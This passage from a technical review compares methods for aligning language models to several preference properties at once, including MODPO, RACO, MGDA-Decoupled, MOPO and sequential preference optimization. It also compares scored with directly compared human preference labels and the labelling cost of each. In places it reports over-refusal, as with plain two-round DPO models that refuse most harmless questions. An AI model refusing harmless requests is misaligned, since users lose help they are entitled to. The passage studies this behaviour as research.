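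### Unequal weights

An earlier method allows the properties to have different weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which replaces the average reward with a weighted sum. The weights $w_k$ add up to one. The same steps as before give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\,\Delta u - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\Delta r_j\Big)\Big]$$

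where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of pairs labelled on property $k$. With equal weights, every $w_k$ is $1/n$. The first factor then becomes $n$ and each ratio $w_j/w_k$ becomes 1, which leaves $n\,\Delta u - \sum_{j \neq k} \Delta r_j$, the expression in DFPO.

DFPO trains the language model on the labels for every property, while MODPO trains it on the labels for one property and uses reward models for the rest. The choice of that property affects how much each labelled pair counts in training. Suppose there are two properties, $\Delta u$ is zero, and the reward model scores the rejected response higher by 1. The pair's training weight falls from 0.5 to 0.44 if the labelled property has a weight of 0.8, but to 0.02 if it has a weight of 0.2. In the second case, the reward model almost completely cancels the effect of the annotator's label.

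Zhou and colleagues note that developers without any preference labels can use random ones, which act as a dummy property that has no effect on the trained model. In that case, the language model learns about the properties only from the reward models.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset closely related to PKU-SafeRLHF, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first experiment, they simulated the labels with two existing reward models and treated the same models' scores as the ground truth for evaluation. MODPO reached better combinations of the two properties than *DPO loss weighting*, which takes a weighted sum of the properties' DPO losses. It also beat *DPO soups*, which trains one model per property and averages their parameters. The advantage over loss weighting is expected from the derivation, since loss weighting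 is a weighted form of pooling. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this advantage to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of labels at once.

MODPO also did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum of rewards. It was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning can easily lead a model to refuse to answer, which is harmless. A second experiment used annotators' labels, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the trained models with the starting model. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

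MODPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute than reinforcement learning. Training one language model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning on the first task, and 9.4 and 34.0 hours on the second, answering questions from a given text. Developers train MODPO's reward models once and reuse them for every set of weights, so each language model takes about as much compute to train as with DPO. The evidence on quality is weaker for the second task, because Zhou and colleagues evaluated the answers with the same reward models they had used in training. They did not use human judges for either task.

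### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Other methods avoid reward models by keeping a separate DPO loss for each property and using the gradients of these losses. A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest, so training takes a step in the opposite direction. The gradients of two properties conflict if a step that lowers one loss raises the other. This can happen even when few pairs have conflicting labels, because it depends on the model's parameters as well as the labels.

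If the gradients of two losses each have length 1 and their inner product is −0.6, a small gradient-descent step using their weighted average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.68 but raises the second at a rate of 0.28. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that adjusts the step to limit such increases. RACO is based on conflict-averse gradient descent, a technique from multi-task learning.

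1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each property's DPO loss and their weighted average $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Find the mixture of gradients $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, with shares $p_i$ that add up to one, that minimises $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. Adding this mixture to the step gives the best result for the property that gains least.
3. Cap each share at the property's own weight, so that $\tilde{p}_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
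4. Add to $g_0$ a correction in the direction of $\sum_i \tilde{p}_i g_i$, with a length of $c\,\|g_0\|$, and move the parameters against the sum.

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. In the example, with $c$ at 0.4, the whole correction goes towards the second property. The first loss then falls at a rate of 0.51 instead of 0.68, and the second stays almost level instead of rising.

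Chen, Li and colleagues added the cap in step 3 because the correction can otherwise favour a property the user considers unimportant. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for conciseness, but step 2 gives them shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The cap reduces the share for conciseness to 0.2, so quality makes up 60% of the correction instead of 30%. If step 2 puts the full share on one property, as in the example with the two gradients, the cap has no effect, because step 4 restores the correction to its full length.

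RACO provably converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as does ordinary loss weighting. It therefore does not solve the problem with pooling. If A leads by 6 on one property and trails by 1.5 on two others, the equally weighted sum of DPO losses is still lowest when B is slightly ahead. A large model has many points where the gradient is zero, and RACO's correction can help training reach a better one, but it doesn't redirect training towards the average reward.

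The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had chosen the higher-quality summary in each pair, and a rule labeled the shorter one as more concise. The two labels disagreed on 60% of pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that works without reward models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of the Llama model's summaries, but only RACO also improved their conciseness. RACO also had the best Pareto front for both models across five sets of weights.

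These results measure how strongly the model favoured the chosen summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, using $\sigma$ of the difference in log-probability, averaged over the pairs for each property. If a pair's two labels conflict, its two values add up to 1, so a gain on quality is an equal loss on conciseness. Any improvement in both averages must therefore come from pairs on which the labels agree. RACO may be better at learning from those pairs without losing as much on the rest, but it can't reconcile the conflicting labels.

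The second experiment used annotators' labels from BeaverTails and covered the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. When judge models scored each response, RACO generally had a better front. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared responses directly. RACO won between 53% and 77% of these comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and between 47% and 71% with equal weights, depending on the model and the rival method. When harmlessness had most of the weight, some rival methods beat RACO because they gave up more helpfulness to be safer. RACO needs tuning, since the best $c$ ranged from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models to 0.8 for the base models.

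*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) chooses the gradient weights automatically instead of letting the user set them. The original multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. A step against that vector lowers every loss, if any such step exists. But the shortest vector tends to lie close to the smallest gradient, so a property whose gradient is tiny because the model has already learned it can dominate the weighted average and stall training. MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss before computing the weights, which gives more weight to properties whose loss is still large relative to their gradient. It then applies these weights to the original gradients.

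Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, simulating a label for each property from GPT-4's scores. They used all six response pairs for each prompt and dropped ties. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with the highest-scoring response in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

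| Training | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| DPO on summed scores | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Equal weights on the four losses | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate on overall quality by 2.3 points over the starting model and was the only method with a statistically significant gain. But weighting the losses equally came within 0.7 points of it on every property, so the choice of gradient weights made little difference. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a simpler version that scales every gradient to the same length did slightly better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four properties. All methods stayed close to the starting model, perhaps because training used a high $\beta$ of 0.5 and only one pass over the data.

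### Setting minimum levels

Weights can be hard to choose. It isn't obvious what a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety would mean for a model's behaviour. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, instead maximise one primary property and set a minimum level for each of the others. Their method, MOPO, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y \succ y')\big] \ge b_k \text{ for each secondary property } k$$

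Here $y$ is a response from the model being trained, and $y'$ is a response from the source of the dataset's responses. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is $p$ on the primary property and $q_k$ on secondary property $k$. The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. If harmlessness has a minimum $b_k$ of 0.6, the model's responses must be more harmless than the dataset's at least 60% of the time on average.

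For a given prompt, the solution has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[p(y \succ y') + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y \succ y')\Big]\Big)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ acts as a weight that training adjusts automatically, raising it while property $k$ is below its minimum and lowering it once the property is safely above. A win rate estimated from a limited dataset may be too high, so MOPO applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate.

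MOPO needs no reward models. It measures each property by the average chance of beating $y'$, a Borda score, rather than by the average reward, so a huge lead counts for no more than a certain win. The minimums stop the primary property from overriding the others, which pooling can't guarantee. They hold only on average, so individual responses can fall below them.

Setting minimum levels for rewards can produce some solutions that weighting the rewards can't. In one of Agnihotri and colleagues' toy problems, prompts and responses are numbers from 0 to 1. With the prompt at 0, the first reward is $y^2$ and the second is $-\log(1+y)$. A larger response raises the first and lowers the second, so every response is a possible trade-off. But a weighted sum is highest at 0 or 1, whatever the weights. Maximizing the first reward while keeping the second at or above −0.41 gives a response of about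 0.5.

In this example, a model that gave the response 0 half the time and 1 the other half would have a higher average on both rewards than one that always gave 0.5. Minimum levels are therefore most useful to developers who want every response to be a compromise, but MOPO's minimums apply to averages, so they don't ensure that.

On these toy problems, where the true Pareto front is known, Agnihotri and colleagues compared several ways to train with DPO on simulated labels. Training on one property's labels ignored the other property. Using only the pairs on which both labels agreed left out every trade-off, and labels from a weighted sum favoured one balance. All three missed large parts of the front, while MOPO came close to it. Agnihotri and colleagues also trained language models with billions of parameters on human preference data and report that MOPO achieved higher rewards than other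 methods. Agnihotri's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), includes fronts for phi-1.5, a small language model, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts.

### Training on one property after another

A developer can also run DPO on helpfulness first and then on harmlessness. The risk is that the second round undoes the first. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce this risk by requiring the rewards from earlier rounds to stay above a minimum. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi_1$ the model after the first round and $\pi_2$ the model in the second round. Their loss for the second round is

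$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\,\phi_1\big)\big], \qquad \phi_i = \log\frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are now labeled for the second property, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects the first. The term $\beta\phi_1$ is the gap in implicit reward that the model learned in the first round. Like the reward model's gap in MODPO, it lowers the weight of pairs on which the two properties disagree. Sequential preference optimization (SPO) needs no separate reward model because the model from the first round supplies the scores. Developers can save and reuse these scores, which keeps the extra computation small.

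In theory, the protection should hardly be necessary. If both rounds reached their exact optimum, the first would multiply the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r_1/\beta)$ and the second would multiply the result by $\exp((\alpha r_1 + r_2)/\beta)$, up to normalization. The final model would then be optimal for the combined reward $(1+\alpha)r_1 + r_2$. Even with $\alpha = 0$, which is plain DPO in two rounds, both properties would have equal weight, as the average-reward goal requires.

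Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of about 26,900 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which they modified to include more contradictions, such as harmless but unhelpful refusals. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 increased the helpfulness reward after the second round from 1.42 to 6.82 and lowered the harmlessness reward from 2.29 to 1.18. In theory, this change in $\alpha$ would raise the weight on helpfulness by just a tenth. The large effect suggests that training on a limited set of pairs, each with a single label, ends far from the theoretical optimum.

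GPT-4 then compared SPO's responses with those of other models on two sets of questions about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. The table shows how often SPO won with the 7B model.

| SPO compared with | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
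| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 68.6% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| DPO on a combined label | 87.3% | 77.9% | 57.7% | 55.4% |

SPO was almost as good as each single-property model on that model's own property, and much better on the other. Plain DPO in two rounds was safer but far less helpful. It refused to answer 62.5% of 200 harmless questions after one pass over the harmlessness data and 46% after five, while SPO refused none. The added refusals in the training data probably exaggerate this difference. Lou and colleagues simulated the combined label in the last row with a rule that puts harmlessness first and picks at random when both responses are harmless. This makes it a weak comparison, because the rule ignores the helpfulness label for those pairs.

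The order of the rounds also matters. Lou and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, to avoid overfitting to harmlessness on the modified one. On the original dataset, they trained on harmlessness first, and SPO beat plain two-round DPO in about 77% of comparisons on harmlessness but only 53% to 56% on helpfulness. In both experiments, SPO's main advantage was on the property trained first.

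They also trained on four properties from HelpSteer2, one after another. The preferences for each property come from annotators' scores. SPO beat plain sequential DPO in 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three properties (helpfulness, correctness and coherence) and in 49% on the last, verbosity.

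## Do rankings computed from scores match what annotators choose when asked directly?

Rankings computed from scores match annotators' direct choices on most pairs, and the mismatches are mainly pairs with equal or close scores. Most of the evidence comes from HelpSteer2, where the same people scored two responses and then compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) released the comparisons in October 2024, when the scores were already public.

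Wang and colleagues cite two comparisons of these formats from survey research. Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that ratings and rankings describe people's overall preferences about equally well but capture different aspects of them. McCarty and Shrum found in 2000 that forced choices separate the options more than ratings do.

### Scoring first, comparing second

Each annotator saw a prompt and two responses. They first scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder at small differences. They could avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid. Annotators also explained their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues planned for three to five people to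 label each pair.

The guidelines told annotators to compare responses on instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority. If two responses were tied on everything else, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. In one of the guidelines' examples, the prompt asks for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. One response uses capital letters and claims that exercise increases oxygen emissions, so the other is "much better".

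A weighted sum of scores can follow a strict order of priority only if the weights differ greatly. With four properties scored from 0 to 4, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 would work. A one-point lead on the first property then adds 125, just more than the 124 that a response could lose by trailing by four points on all the others. A plain mean gives every property the same weight. Under the guidelines, annotators also consider formatting, which is not among the five scored properties. Annotators may not have followed the order strictly, but their instructions for comparing responses differed from any formula that developers usually apply to scores.

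To combine the annotators' choices, Wang and colleagues coded them from −3 to 3, with no zero. For each pair, they took the three choices closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were more than two points apart. Of the remaining pairs, 22% had a rounded average of zero. Wang and colleagues kept those for analysis but not for training, which left 7,118 pairs.

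Annotators could not choose a tie, so a zero can only come from averaging. It usually means that three annotators all saw a slight difference but split two to one on which response was better. For example, choices of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero. The filter has already removed any other mix of positive and negative choices, because they are more than two points apart. So on every pair kept for training, the annotators whose choices counted all picked the same response.

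### Where scores and choices differ

The combined preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. The scores differed by one point in 58% of the slight preferences and by three or four points in 93% of the strongest preferences. The published percentages imply roughly the following breakdown of all pairs.

| | One response preferred | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|
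| Helpfulness scores differ | 66% | 7% |
| Helpfulness scores are equal | 12% | 15% |

About 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness scores, but in 45.5% of these, annotators still consistently preferred one response. About 7% of all pairs have different scores but no overall preference, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement among annotators. Direct comparisons therefore order about 78% of pairs and helpfulness scores about 73%, though the pairs are partly different. With a correlation this high, annotators can't often have preferred the response with the lower score.

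Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as a sign that comparing responses directly reveals smaller differences than a five-point scale does. This is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 when one is a little better. But some of these preferences could be due to chance. If three annotators chose by flipping a coin, all three would pick the same response 25% of the time. Agreement is more likely when more people label a pair, because only the three closest choices are used. If all preferences are slight, at least three of four coin-flippers would agree 62.5% of the time, and at least three of five always would. Without knowing how many people labelled the tied pairs, we can't tell how 45.5% compares with chance.

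The length rule may also explain some of the preferences. Annotators who found two responses equally good had to pick the shorter one, so consistent choices do not necessarily mean that the scores missed a difference in quality.

Two responses that both get a 3 for helpfulness may differ on correctness or verbosity, so a formula that includes those scores could rank one above the other. The 45.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a ranking based on all five properties would tie two responses when annotators would prefer one.

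Conversely, the correlation of 0.90 may overstate how well such a ranking would match annotators' direct choices, because it uses only helpfulness, the property closest to an overall rating. A plain mean would give complexity and verbosity as much weight as correctness, but the annotators' written explanations suggest that they did not. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, to check which properties each explanation discussed.

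| Property | Share of explanations that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |

These shares don't measure how much each property influenced the choices. An annotator can mention a property that barely affected the choice, and coherence may come up less because most responses were already coherent. Still, a formula that counts complexity as much as correctness seems unlikely to match these annotators' choices.

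Annotators scored the responses before choosing between them, which probably also raised the correlation. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is likely to choose the first, if only to be consistent. If one group had scored the responses and another had compared them, the correlation might well have been weaker.

The direct comparison showed little sign of introducing its own bias towards one position. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9% for the first. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last in both tasks.

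### How much annotators agree with each other

If people disagree about which response is better, a ranking computed from scores can't match all their choices. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Preferences included | Kappa |
|---|---|
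| All | 0.489 |
| The three closest per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |

For comparison, the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 had a kappa of 0.791. Removing the choices that disagree most is bound to raise agreement, and the last step removes pairs because annotators split on them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people agree more when they compare responses than when they score them. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well one annotator's choice predicts another's.

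At least under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement can reflect annotators' personal biases as well as noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this model. It assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's hidden score and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair.

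Under these assumptions, a split vote contains information about the gap between two responses' hidden scores. If two thirds of a large group prefer response A to response B, A's score is higher by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Keeping only unanimous pairs discards this information. HelpSteer2-Preference partly makes up for the loss by recording how strong each preference is.

### Reward models trained on scores and on comparisons

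Wang and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same responses, so they trained reward models on each, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The models trained on scores learned to predict the score of a single response by minimising the squared error. Those trained on comparisons used one of three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss.

- The plain version is the usual $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's lead in reward.
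- The margin version, $-\log\sigma(\Delta r - m)$, subtracts the strength $m$ of the preference (1, 2 or 3), much as Cui and colleagues did with the gap between scores.
- The scaled version, $-m\log\sigma(\Delta r)$, multiplies the loss by the strength, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times.

The margin loss and the scaled loss treat correct predictions differently. Suppose annotators found the chosen response much better than the rejected one, and the model scores it higher by 1. The margin loss is 2.13, the same as when annotators slightly preferred the chosen response and the model scores it lower by 1. The scaled loss is 0.94 in the first case and 1.31 in the second, so it penalises the wrong order more.

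Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model is right when it gives the better response the higher reward. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Scores for all five properties | 92.4% |
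| Comparisons, plain | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then pairs converted from scores, scaled | 92.9% |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons, scaled | 93.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Wang and colleagues evaluated up to four saved versions of each model and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. They later found that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark. Removing these prompts from the training data of the best model in the table lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 93.3%, so a minor change to the data can shift accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

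By that standard, helpfulness scores and scaled comparisons did equally well, although the comparison models had fewer responses to learn from because the filters had removed many of the pairs. The gap between plain and scaled comparisons was larger. Plain comparisons, which standard DPO uses, identify the chosen and rejected responses but not the strength of the preference. They gave a result 1.5 points lower than helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them. However, the margin version did no better than the plain one, so how the loss uses preference strength also matters.

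The lower result for five properties isn't evidence against combining their scores, because it must come from how the model trained on five targets at once or from random variation. To combine the scores into one reward, Wang and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each property and kept the combination that worked best on RewardBench. One option gave all the weight to helpfulness, so the search would have found it if ignoring the other four scores had given 93.0%.

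The best results came from training on both kinds of label. Further training on scaled comparisons raised the accuracy of the model trained on helpfulness scores from 93.0% to 93.7%, while training it on pairs converted from the scores gave 92.9%. This suggests that the direct choices contain information that the scores do not, though the difference is only 0.8 points. The gain also depended on the strength of the preferences, since plain comparisons gave 92.7% from the same starting point and the margin version gave 93.0%.

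Reversing the order didn't work. A model trained first on comparisons and then on helpfulness scores reached 92.2%. Wang and colleagues think this is because Bradley-Terry training can produce rewards anywhere between about −35 and 5, a poor starting point for predicting scores from 0 to 4. They also improved the best model by extrapolation, which moves its parameters further in the direction that training on comparisons had moved them. After they searched for the best distance, accuracy reached 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard at the time.

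Cleaning the labels affected accuracy at least as much as the type of label did. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when Wang and colleagues kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3% when they also averaged all the annotators' choices instead of the three most similar.

RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough for picking the best of several responses, since any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leads to the same pick. But a developer who wants to remove every bad answer from a dataset needs a measure of absolute quality, such as the helpfulness score. The extrapolated model's rewards ranged from about −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse response.

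Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs converted from scores did comparatively poorly. They attribute this to people having different expectations when they rate responses one at a time than when they rank them. Language models trained with DPO also did better on direct choices than on converted pairs, but those pairs were based on differences in helpfulness alone. No experiment compared language models trained on direct choices with ones trained on rankings from an aggregate of all five properties, which is the comparison that matters most for the usual score-based methods.

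### Near-ties and doubtful pairs in other datasets

The annotator in UltraFeedback is GPT-4, whose choices can differ from people's. RewardBench gives some indication of this, because GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for part of its hard chat category and people supplied the rest. Wang and colleagues' best model came within about 2 points of the strongest rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the parts labelled by people, but was 11 to 19 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. The rival's training data apparently included GPT-4's judgements, which may have helped that model predict GPT-4's preferences.

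Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the pairs in five public DPO datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX, in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher reward in only 70% to 80% of UltraFeedback pairs. The rate was similar for HelpSteer2, where Djuhera and colleagues ignored the direct choices and built pairs from the mean of the property scores. Unlike the experiments with helpfulness alone, this tests a ranking based on an aggregate, but it compares the ranking with a reward model's scores instead of people's choices.

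Some of the remaining 20% to 30% are mistakes by the reward model rather than errors in the rankings. The model was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't an independent check on that dataset. TuluDPO and ORPO, two mixtures of pairs from many sources, had similar rates of disagreement, so score-based rankings may be no worse in this respect than other preference data.

Some of the disagreement comes from pairs whose responses barely differ in quality. In some UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4 gave the chosen and the rejected response the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. In HelpSteer2, the reward differences between paired responses clustered around zero, which suggests many pairs contain two similarly good responses.

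Djuhera and colleagues tested whether removing near-ties helps, using HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset of human preferences. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on all of the pairs and on two subsets selected with the reward model. The table shows average results on public benchmarks.

| Pairs used for training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| The 40% with the largest reward gaps | 50.5% | 57.8% |
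| Only those where the reward model agreed with the label | 52.3% | 58.8% |

Keeping only the pairs with large gaps made both models slightly worse, while removing pairs with a doubtful order made them slightly better. But the first filter discards 60% of the pairs, so the models may have got worse because they had less data, not because near-ties are useful. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and changes of about a point on them are weak evidence of which responses people would prefer.

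Djuhera and colleagues also built a new mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They selected pairs that had well-written prompts and a preference order the reward model agreed with, then adjusted the balance of tasks. UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but raised the average result from 54.0% to 56.0% for Llama and from 59.6% to 62.1% for Qwen. Only about 4% of its pairs come from UltraFeedback, and they applied several filters at once, so the gain doesn't show the effect of removing only the pairs that GPT-4 scored equally or nearly equally.

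## How many labels does each approach need?

Scoring $n$ responses to a prompt on each of $K$ properties takes $nK$ labels. Comparing every pair of responses takes $n(n-1)/2$ labels if each pair gets one overall preference label, or $Kn(n-1)/2$ if each pair gets a preference label for every property.

| Labels for one prompt with four properties | Two responses | Four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Property scores | 8 | 16 |
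| Overall preference labels for every pair | 1 | 6 |
| Per-property preference labels for every pair | 4 | 24 |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses per prompt, so comparing loses its advantage over scoring as developers add responses. Per-property comparisons require as many labels as scores when there are three responses and more labels when there are more responses, regardless of the number of properties. Overall comparisons require more labels than scoring four properties only when there are more than nine responses. UltraFeedback required about 1.02 million property scores. Comparing all its response pairs would take 384,000 overall labels or 1.54 million per-property labels.

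Annotators don't have to compare every pair, because some choices imply others. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) uses best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four items and pick the best and the worst. Those two picks settle five of the six comparisons and leave the middle two items unordered. With four responses judged on each of four properties, eight picks would settle 20 of the 24 comparisons.

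Standard DPO needs only one pair of responses per prompt, with one label for which is better overall. The usual UltraFeedback pair is chosen using 16 scores across four responses. The extra scores identify the best of the four, which a single comparison between two of them can't do.

### Why a score and a comparison are not equal units of work

An annotator can score a response after reading it alone but has to read two responses to compare them. A score from 1 to 5 also carries up to 2.3 bits of information, while a choice between two responses carries at most one. Researchers can also turn scores into comparisons later. These are reasons to collect scores instead of comparisons if people score as accurately as they compare.

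Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 participants per task. Some participants, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, and the rest picked the item with the higher number from each pair. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

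| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, computed from numbers | Time, comparing | Time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. The difference was small in the tagline task, which is the most similar to judging a language model's responses. Taglines have no correct ranking, so the error figures for that task show how often participants disagreed with one another.

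Each time is the median for a whole task. If each of the ten taglines appeared in just one pair, participants made five comparisons at about 50 seconds each or gave ten scores at about 34 seconds each. Comparing would then have taken less time per tagline than scoring, but more time per label.

Shah and colleagues also worked out how errors shrink as more labels are collected. If $m$ scores cover $d$ items evenly and the noise in one score has standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best achievable mean squared error is $d\sigma_c^2/m$. For comparisons, they used the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but has normally distributed noise. The error is again proportional to $1/m$, but it also depends on how noisy the comparisons are and how far apart the items can be. Doubling the number of labels halves the error for scores and roughly halves it for comparisons, so having more labels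 doesn't by itself favour either method.

Shah and colleagues' theory doesn't establish how many scores are equivalent to one comparison, because its upper and lower limits on the comparison error differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They recommend first measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers. Known answers are easier to get for the area of a circle than for the helpfulness of a response.

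Annotators can spend most of their time reading the language model's responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. If judging another property is similarly quick, labeling one pair for four properties takes far less than four times as long as labeling it for one.

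*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports shorter times. With long pauses excluded, 21 evaluators averaged 56 seconds per judgement on harmlessness and 57 seconds on helpfulness. Asking them to explain their reasoning added about five minutes per item.

Two small studies that compared formats found little difference in speed. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a group making binary choices took 45 seconds per example and a group using a five-point scale took 53. Each group had only five people, so a couple of slow workers could explain the gap. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which had eight participants, found that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings. Rating a caption took about ten seconds, and participants spent much of that time reading.

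When a language model is the annotator, comparing responses can take more judgements than scoring them. The model may favour whichever response comes first or second, so *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, repeats each comparison with the responses swapped. Comparing every pair of four responses this way on four properties would take 48 judgements. UltraFeedback got its 16 scores per prompt from four requests, one for each property. *TaP* still uses comparisons because models often give similar responses identical scores.

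### Labelling each pair on one property

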